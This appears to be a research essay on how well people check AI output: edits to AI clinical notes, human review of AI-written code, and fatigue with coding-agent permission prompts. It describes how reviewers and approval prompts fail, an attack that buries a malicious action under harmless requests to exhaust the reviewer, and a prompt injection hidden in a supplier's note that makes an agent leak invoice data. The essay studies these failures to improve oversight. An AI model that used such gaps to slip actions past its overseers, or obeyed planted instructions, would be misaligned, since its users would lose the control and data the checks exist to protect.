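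Clinicians in an emergency department mostly added text to AI-drafted notes. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covered 248 notes and found that clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. At least half of the notes therefore had no deletions, which means clinicians removed no invented statements from them. Those drafts may have contained no invented statements, or the clinicians may have missed them.

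### What edit rates hide

Whether someone edited a draft doesn't show whether the final version is correct, since they may have missed its worst error or had nothing to fix. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on both edits and errors from a trial at the University of California, Davis. In 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of notes untouched. Doctors who rated 356 drafts in a separate exercise reported at least one problem in 32% and a potentially serious one in 5.3%, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it.

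Taylor and colleagues did not match edits to errors in individual notes. But if the two samples were alike, the totals set some limits. Doctors edited about 85% of notes, and only 32% had a problem to correct, so at least

85% − 32% = 53%

of all notes had edits but no reported problem. The totals reveal much less about missed errors. Every draft with a serious error could have been among the 15% that nobody touched, or none of them could.

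Doctors who edit more do not necessarily report more problems. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes, yet reported no problems in the 26 drafts they rated. Family doctors changed 8% and reported problems in some of theirs. The trial included just three ear, nose and throat doctors, so their personal habits could account for the difference. Across the trial, the average share of words each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

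In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised AI-written and physician-written summaries of hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They edited an average of 31.5% of the AI-written summaries and 44.8% of the physician-written ones, so the edits to the AI summaries don't by themselves show that the model was unreliable.

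The amount of editing researchers find depends on how they measure it. Where the Dutch clinicians kept a substantial part of a draft, its median overlap with the sent message was 86% on one standard score and 51% on another. Both scores count matching words and give no extra weight to important ones. Correcting the dose in a 300-word note might change one word, while turning its paragraphs into bullet points could change far more of the text and leave the wrong dose in place.

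### Whether people edit less with experience

These records are better evidence that use grew than that scrutiny declined. The security analysts used their agent on 1.4% of tickets in its first four weeks and on 47.9% in the last four of the 15 weeks measured. In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, use of drafted replies rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, although nurses had joined the group by then. Neither increase shows that the same people edited less over time.

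Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals track the shares of heavily edited and untouched notes to notice if doctors become less vigilant. This would take little effort because the software can calculate both figures automatically. But untouched notes could also become more common because the model has improved or because doctors have adjusted its settings to suit them. To tell these explanations apart, a hospital would need to compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the visits, count the errors, and see what share remained in the signed notes. Repeating this every few months would show whether doctors were missing more of the errors or had fewer to correct.

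## How much AI-written code a second person reviews

The person who sends an AI-drafted email or signs an AI-drafted visit note is usually the last to check it. On software teams, the developer who delegated the work often submits the code as a pull request, and a colleague reads the change, asks questions, and approves it or requests corrections before it is merged into the main code. This review is separate from the developer's own reading of the result and from any approvals the developer gave while the agent was working.

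A second person can catch mistakes that the first cannot see. Suppose a developer mistakenly tells an agent that all prices in a database include tax. The agent's code does what she asked, so she finds nothing wrong with it. A colleague who works on billing may spot the problem at once. But the colleague did not watch the agent work, may not know what the developer wanted, and has other things to do.

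Because reviewers leave comments and approvals on pull requests, researchers can measure the review rate across thousands of changes, though not the detection rate.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests by adopting AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

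The share of pull requests that at least one colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that a colleague approved without writing anything stayed at around half. The share that AI reviewers commented on rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of changes without human review grew much faster than these percentages suggest, because the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests. The unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%, so

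growth in changes without human review = 3.1 × 32% ÷ 11% ≈ 9

For every 100 pull requests the company had produced before, the figures work out as follows:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A colleague wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A colleague approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

This calculation assumes both sets of figures start from the same period. He and colleagues measure the growth in volume from January to April 2025, but they do not give a date for the 89%. If a second person had reviewed 85% of pull requests in those months, the number without human review would have grown six- to sevenfold. At 92%, it would have grown about twelvefold.

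The table also shows that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two thirds more, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals, which, like unedited drafts, don't show whether the person checked the work carefully.

Among the company's pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume surged, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered because fewer of them received written human comments. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes without a person.

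After the company set its goal, people reviewed AI-labelled changes almost as often as comparable changes without the label. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the AI label were 0.2 percentage points less likely to get a human review. Even if every change had carried the label, that gap would explain only 0.2 points of the 21-point fall. AI-labelled changes also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review.

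This comparison is limited because few unlabelled changes were left by the end, and developers may have used AI for safer work. It also misses any effect AI had on all of a developer's changes, labelled or not. If AI tripled a team's output and the team's reviewers skipped a third of all changes, the comparison would show no gap.

### What revert rates miss

If less human review had let many more serious mistakes through, developers should have had to undo more changes. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

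He and colleagues also looked for repairs other than reverts. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository (a project's store of code) than after another change. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The researchers could not tell whether a fix was for the newly merged code.

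These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are weaker evidence that the missing reviews did no harm, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Reverts therefore don't capture security holes that nobody has exploited, code that works but is hard to maintain, or serious faults that must be fixed in place because other developers have already built on them.

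Rapid growth in the number of pull requests can also hide a rise in reverts. If faults take three months to surface and the number of pull requests doubles in that time, the reverts are divided by twice as many pull requests, which halves the apparent rate.

Other research suggests that many faults stay in the code or get repaired later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems flagged by automatic code scanners were still in the latest version of the software. In another study it cites, people modified agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of their changes were corrections. Revert rates also differ between agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers reverted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones. That could mean the code was better, Codex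 got easier tasks, or people examined its work less after merging.

### Open-source projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no record of a review for 61.4% of the pull requests, and only AI tools had reviewed another 22.7%. People had taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

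That sounds like neglect of AI-written code, but many human-written changes in open-source projects get no review either. In the projects where the dataset contained both kinds, the shares with any human reviewer were almost equal:

AI-written: (552 + 2,344) ÷ 9,616 = 30.1%

human-written: (920 + 1,718 − 920) ÷ 5,574 = 30.8%

The first number in each bracket is the number of pull requests that only people reviewed. Subtracting it from the total gives the number that people and AI tools reviewed together (for human-written changes, 1,718 − 920 = 798).

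In these projects, 28.9% of AI-written pull requests had no review of any kind, compared with 34.5% of human-written ones. The headline result therefore depends mostly on the other projects, where, by subtraction, 74% of AI-written pull requests had no recorded review and people took part in reviewing only 10%. Some of those projects may have a single maintainer and nobody else to review the code. Without human-written changes for comparison, it is unclear whether AI-written code was reviewed less often there.

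About 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per AI-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts include everything from detailed criticism to "thanks". Duma and colleagues did not adjust them for the size or difficulty of the changes.

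They also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it. By that standard, the rate of human review at the company that He and colleagues studied would have fallen from about 39% to 21%, instead of from 89% to 68%. The two studies' rates therefore can't be compared with each other, though rates within each study can.

### Whether the person who delegated counts as a reviewer

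Human review of agents' work became more common in a larger sample of open-source projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed at about 14%. But a review counted as human even if the only person taking part was the developer who had launched the agent.

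Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part. These figures are averages across projects for the whole period, with small projects counting as much as large ones:

| People taking part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

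The share of agent-written changes that had an independent reviewer depends on whether the developer who launched the agent can count as one. If the agent is considered the author, she can, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48% for human-written changes. The share drops to 25.4% if the agent is considered a tool, because the developer is then checking her own work.

The lower figure is the relevant one for a second check, because a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction will probably bring the same mistake to the review, as in the example of prices and tax. On this measure, agent-written code was about half as likely as human-written code to get a second person's attention. The near-equal rates that Duma and colleagues found may hide some of this difference, because a comment from the person who launched the agent could count as human participation there too.

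### Repositories for AI research

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question AI researchers to find out whether the researchers understand the work they direct. To see whether human attention is declining, they studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations involved in AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents left traces in the records, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

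In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of pull requests with traces of AI use and 78.8% of those without. The gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of core contributors, with rates of 78.1% and 78.2%. For example, if two projects each merge 100 AI-written changes, one might have 20 core contributors who review 80 of its changes, and the other two who review 30. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 55%, but weighting by contributors gives 75%. The unweighted gap in June therefore came largely from projects where a few people merged a lot of AI-written code.

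Review was far less common for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, or more than three a day. People reviewed only 19.8% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, or 43.9% with the contributor weighting. Bodkin and colleagues selected the 42 accounts by volume alone and did not check whether the accounts used AI, although they call them "fleet operators", which suggests people running many agents at once. The review rate for such accounts was already only about 50% in early 2024.

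The monthly figures, added up across all merged pull requests, show that the human review rate fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, the rate barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.1%. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, it rose slightly, from 76% to 78%, even with the high-volume accounts included. The overall decline therefore came from a few high-volume accounts, and mostly from their work in newer or less regularly active projects.

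Reviewers wrote fewer comments for each line of code. Among the changes that people reviewed, comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate in those with no trace of AI, and to 36% in those with some trace. Excluding the high-volume accounts, people wrote about twice as many comments in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, but on more than four times as much code.

In these comparisons, the group without traces of AI use also includes some AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace. This makes any real difference between AI-written and human-written code look smaller than it is. Also, when an agent submits a pull request from its own account, the person who launched it may count as an independent reviewer.

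### Authorship or volume

Review could decline because people treat AI-written code differently, or because there is too much code of every kind to read. If authorship were the main cause, AI-written changes should get less review than human-written ones in the same place at the same time. If volume were the main cause, review should decline for both.

The volume of code explains the fall in the review rate better than whether AI wrote a particular change. At the company, the same author's AI-labelled and unlabelled changes were almost equally likely to be reviewed, while the overall rate fell by 21 points. In the AI research repositories, weighting by contributor removed the gap, comments per line fell for both groups, and the accounts that merged the most had the least review. On this account, AI still matters because it makes it easy to write more code than colleagues can read.

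But the volume of code does not determine how much review happens. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, within a year agent-written changes became more likely to get some human review. Companies can also hire reviewers, limit how much code people submit, or, like the company He and colleagues studied, hand reviews to AI.

Whether an agent or a person wrote a change seems to matter more for who reviews it and how. In open-source projects, agent-written changes were less likely to be reviewed by a second person and received fewer substantive comments. But the evidence on review effort is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

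Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

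Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the researchers could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would produce the same pattern because reviewers write less when they find less to correct. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If the longer wait reflects a growing backlog, volume may explain part of this change too.

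The right remedy depends on why AI-written code goes unreviewed. Requiring extra human review makes sense if reviewers neglect the code because an AI wrote it. But at a company where 90% of changes carry the AI label, that rule would cover nearly everything, and reviewers would still be short of time. They would need to choose which changes to review by risk instead. Some open-source projects may already do this. Among projects that merged changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that people skipped reviewing 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes.

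## Why permission prompts lose their effect

A permission prompt requires a smaller judgement than a pull request because it covers only one action. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous requests they would stop. Measuring that requires inserting a dangerous request among the ordinary ones and counting the refusals.

### One dangerous command in each session

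In 2026, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was false, so approving it did no damage.

Testers caught the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%) and approved it in the other 910, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

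Testers' low initial catch rate accounts for far more of the failures than their growing inattention during the session. If they had kept up the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved about 874.

The study's design may have made testers less careful than people are at work. They used a purpose-built environment and had none of their own projects at risk, so a tester who thought the environment was disposable could reasonably approve a destructive command. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have trusted the organisers not to let anything go badly wrong.

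Testers had nothing to lose, which can explain a low rate but doesn't so easily explain a fall of two thirds during a session, because they had just as little to lose at the start. Perhaps they gradually learned that nothing bad ever happened. The testers who saw the dangerous prompt late may also have differed from those who saw it early, since Anthropic doesn't report randomizing its position and testers who click quickly may see more prompts.

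Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code's users do with prompts in general, then early in a session they were almost six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, but after 50 prompts they were less than twice as likely.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment when it made automatic approval the default, and in the same announcement it credited that mode with about 25% more pull requests among business customers. It has not published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. People working on their own projects might well do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve 59%.

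### Fatigue and unreadable prompts

The usual explanation for such results is approval fatigue. But people might also read a prompt carefully and still approve a dangerous action, because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If fatigue is the cause, people should catch most of the dangerous requests when rested, catch fewer with each further prompt, and improve again after a break. Changing the prompt's appearance should also help, even if the wording stays the same. If the prompts are unreadable, even rested users should do badly, and only better information would help them.

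The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. The rate was low even early on, which could be because the prompts were unreadable or because the testers had nothing to lose. An experiment could separate the effects of fatigue and unreadable prompts by randomly varying both the number of earlier prompts and the information in the dangerous one. Anthropic's results cover different numbers of earlier prompts but don't compare different kinds of information.

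Both causes can be present at once, and one can lead to the other. If Lena's agent keeps asking her to approve commands she can't understand, she learns that reading them is a waste of time, and she may then skip reading one she would have understood.

### Experiments on repeated security warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. On one account, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first appears, automatically compares later appearances with that model, and responds less when they match. The process is largely unconscious, so someone who intends to read every warning can still habituate.

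In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this with a deliberately dull task that 872 online workers completed. The workers had five minutes to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could. One line in the box counted their answers, and only the "yes" button worked. After a while, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early.

Only 14% of workers who saw an ordinary box followed the instruction the first time it appeared. When the box made workers wait, or do something such as retype the line, before they could press "yes", between 43% and 73% did. The instruction was in plain English and following it saved the workers time, so difficult wording is unlikely to explain the low rate with the ordinary box.

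Everyone in that experiment had seen the box many times. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the researchers varied the number of repetitions and found that the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with heavy repetition. Anthropic's testers showed a similar proportional drop. In the 2014 study, repetition made no difference in two versions that forced people to interact with the changed line.

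The task was artificial, and participants had correctly learned that the line didn't matter. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a more realistic experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own Android phones over three weeks. Before each installation, the students saw a list of the permissions the app wanted. They were told to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

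At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warning design kept changing rejected 76%. The students knew which permissions to refuse, so unreadable prompts can't explain the decline. Some students may have noticed the warnings but decided they were false alarms, since no app did any harm. But both groups had the same reason to decide this, so it doesn't explain why the changing design helped.

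Each student had seen about 70 warnings by the end, and they still rejected over half of the risky apps even when the warning design never changed. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% after 50 prompts. The students had advantages over the testers, since about a third of their warnings were for risky apps and they saw only about five a day. Vance and colleagues also found, using brain scans and eye tracking, that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight. Still, the comparison suggests that repetition alone doesn't reduce detection to 5% when people know what to look for.

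Habituation could still explain some of the testers' poor performance at the start. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two of them in the field, on how habituation to harmless notifications carries over to security warnings. It also found that this carryover is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or require a different kind of response. People who have dismissed thousands of pop-ups may therefore pay little attention to even an agent's first prompt, especially if it looks like those pop-ups.

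### What prompts leave out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, which show what goes wrong outside experiments. Most came from the issue pages of software projects, and others from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In 158 of the reports, someone had suffered actual harm, while the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

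Zhong and colleagues judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. These add up to 111, so six cases involved both.

The 80 cases are indirect evidence of fatigue, because no prompts appeared for users to overlook. Zhong and colleagues explain that users turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants did describe this motive, reporting that they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Only three reported reading prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It* recommends that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect habit or fatigue.

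The 31 cases fit the other explanation. In one, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result, all run together. Codex also offered not to ask again about that type of command, and accepting would have allowed it to edit other files in the same way.

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. A command that builds a program may run code from a package that somebody has tampered with, and that code can steal the user's passwords or keys. Even an expert who read the whole prompt carefully could approve such a command.

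*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products do use richer displays for file edits, which appear as a before-and-after comparison, and for plans, which appear as a summary.

We can't tell from the file-damage reports which cause is more common. People post about disasters but seldom about dangerous commands they refused, so 105 out of 290 is not a failure rate. It is also much easier to identify from a report that someone turned off prompts than that they approved one out of fatigue. The reports do show that both problems have contributed to real damage, and that for some commands, paying more attention would not have been enough to prevent it.

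### People who had seen only a few prompts

If fatigue mattered most, people should do much better in a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in everyday language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

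Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven mistaken actions, compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. Most of the actions they allowed may not have seemed like mistakes to them. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the share blocked to 68%.

These participants had no personal stake either, since the assistant and its accounts were imaginary. So an artificial setting doesn't always make people approve actions carelessly. But these participants had clearer descriptions, fewer prompts and far more unwanted actions to find than Anthropic's testers. It's unclear from the comparison which of these differences mattered.

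Yan also tested whether people would do better with fewer prompts. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of a set of rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but when prompted about one of the seven unwanted actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that was prompted about every action.

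Fewer prompts didn't lead to more careful decisions, at least in a session this short. The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" saw no prompt for that category, which removed some of the strictest judgements. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rule-setting group instead of randomizing them. People who have written rules may feel they have already done the checking, but the experiment didn't test this.

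### A model of a tiring reviewer

A system that asks permission for more actions gives users more chances to stop a dangerous one, but it also tires them. Turan (2026) models this trade-off mathematically in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, building on earlier work about fatigue.

In the model, a guard (a program that screens the agent's actions) gives each action a risk score. Actions that score above a cut-off go to a person, and the rest run automatically. A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low, or because the person reviewing it was too tired to catch it. Lowering the cut-off makes the first failure rarer and the second more common.

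Turan assumes that the reviewer catches everything up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C, and then loses two percentage points with each further review until reaching a floor of 20%. For review number n after C,

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls to 98% at the 26th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

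Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the guard sends the riskiest-looking ones to the reviewer. The top 20 include six dangerous actions, the top 40 include nine, and the top 60 include all ten. The dangerous actions are spread evenly among the others.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions stopped |
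|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 79% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

In the second row, the reviewer is fully reliable for 25 reviews and then declines to 70% by the 40th, averaging 94%. At that rate, the reviewer catches an average of 8.5 of the nine dangerous actions among the 40 sent. Sending 60 actions includes the last dangerous one, but the reviewer tires and catches fewer overall. Sending all 100 results in fewer catches than sending 20.

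The extra requests do harm because many of them use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If they all came at the end of the day, they could only help. An attacker could exploit this by making an agent produce harmless requests first. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

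The numbers in the table are invented, but Turan found the same rise and fall using 125 actions by coding agents. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

The guard's scores in this calculation are real measurements. Turan chose mostly difficult actions and alone decided which were dangerous, and an AI model helped score them. The guard sorted the actions poorly and could catch every dangerous one only by sending almost everything to the reviewer. The reviewer is entirely simulated. Turan chose its capacity, rate of decline and floor without fitting them to data from people, and acknowledges that the rise and fall follows from these assumptions.

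Two of Turan's assumptions fit poorly with the experiments. Turan assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session. Turan also assumes that the reviewer never recovers, but Vance and colleagues found partial recovery overnight.

The reviewer's starting catch rate makes a large difference. Suppose the reviewer in the table catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. The reviewer would then stop an average of 1.0 of the ten dangerous actions when sent 20 actions, 1.5 when sent 40 or 60, and 1.1 when sent 100. The best of these choices stops only half a dangerous action more than the worst. With reviewers like these, asking less often would achieve little unless it also made them better at judging actions.

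### Prompts that state consequences

One way to improve those judgements is to describe what an action will lead to instead of showing only the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on people.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The prompt looks harmless because the recipient and the type of action are acceptable. The new design shows the user's original restriction and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can check that statement by opening the records behind it.

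Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, with 20 people using each of four designs. Half of the requests were unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
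| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The first row supports the view that many prompts are unreadable. Participants approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though they had made only a few decisions and half of all requests were unsafe. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that stating the consequence helps is weaker, because people who saw the same facts in a log did almost as well. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower among people shown the consequence than among those shown the log, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

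Stating the consequence didn't help when the danger depended on how several earlier steps were connected. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence. The design also needs software that can work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test without participants, the researchers' software flagged 107 of 120 violations. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when the software states the wrong consequence.

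The experiment also didn't test fatigue, since nobody made more than 12 decisions after the practice rounds and unsafe requests were common. At the median time per prompt, 50 prompts that stated consequences would take about 28 minutes, compared with about 14 for prompts with short descriptions. A person who had to read that much for every routine action might soon stop reading.

Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce the number of prompts and improve their content. Their system lets the agent work but holds back its file changes until the user sees and accepts a list of them. It interrupts the user earlier only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with this system and 0.9 without it. A program played the user and allowed every request, so the test didn't measure whether people would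 spot a harmful change in the list.

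## Experiments with errors planted in messages and code

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts to see how often people would catch them. Other researchers have planted errors in messages, plans and code, where reviewers have more to read and usually more time to read it.

Planting an error shows whether people catch it. To tell whether working with AI made them miss it, researchers also need a comparison group that did the same work without AI.

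### Doctors replying to patients

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

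- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic reply about stomach viruses to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Five doctors caught the ketoacidosis, which required noticing what the draft left out. At most seven corrected the misspelled drug name, even though it was visible on the screen.

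Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, the number who edited a faulty draft but left the error in was at least

13 − 9 = 4

for every one of the four drafts. Anyone judging these doctors by their edits would have counted them as attentive.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Some of this approval was reasonable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and 80% of the doctors felt the drafts reduced their mental workload. But 19 of the 20 doctors had sent at least one faulty reply, including most of those who believed the drafts were safe.

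All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show whether they would have done better without the drafts. A doctor who wrote every reply from scratch would not have copied the misspelled drug name, but might still have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, did compare work with and without AI. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and, after an hour's break, wrote notes for the same cases by editing AI drafts. The drafts contained errors that the AI had made on its own. There were six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied.

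Five of the six doctors removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. The treatment may have been easy to spot because the doctors had written up the same patient shortly before. The omissions were often not specific to the AI, since 21 of the 36 handwritten notes for those six cases left out the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing details were not very important, whereas the ketoacidosis in the other experiment clearly was.

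Editing the drafts did not make them more accurate overall. Emergency physicians who didn't know how each note had been written scored the unedited drafts at 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited versions at 4.38 and the handwritten notes at 4.20. The raters often disagreed about correctness, and the gap between the unedited and edited drafts is small. Still, the doctors may have introduced some mistakes while removing others, and counting only the planted errors in an experiment would leave out those new mistakes.

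Dangerous errors in real drafts are probably rarer than the errors Biro and colleagues planted, which appeared in four of 18 drafts. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which about 7% of AI drafts replying to hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Biro and colleagues suggest that their doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, doctors might check even less carefully in practice.

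Doctors at work, by contrast, can ignore a bad draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to look for errors in 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Clinicians seem to have filtered out obvious problems such as the wrong patient's name. Failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care was slightly more common in the 132 drafts they used, but the difference amounts to only one or two drafts.

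### Programmers and silent errors

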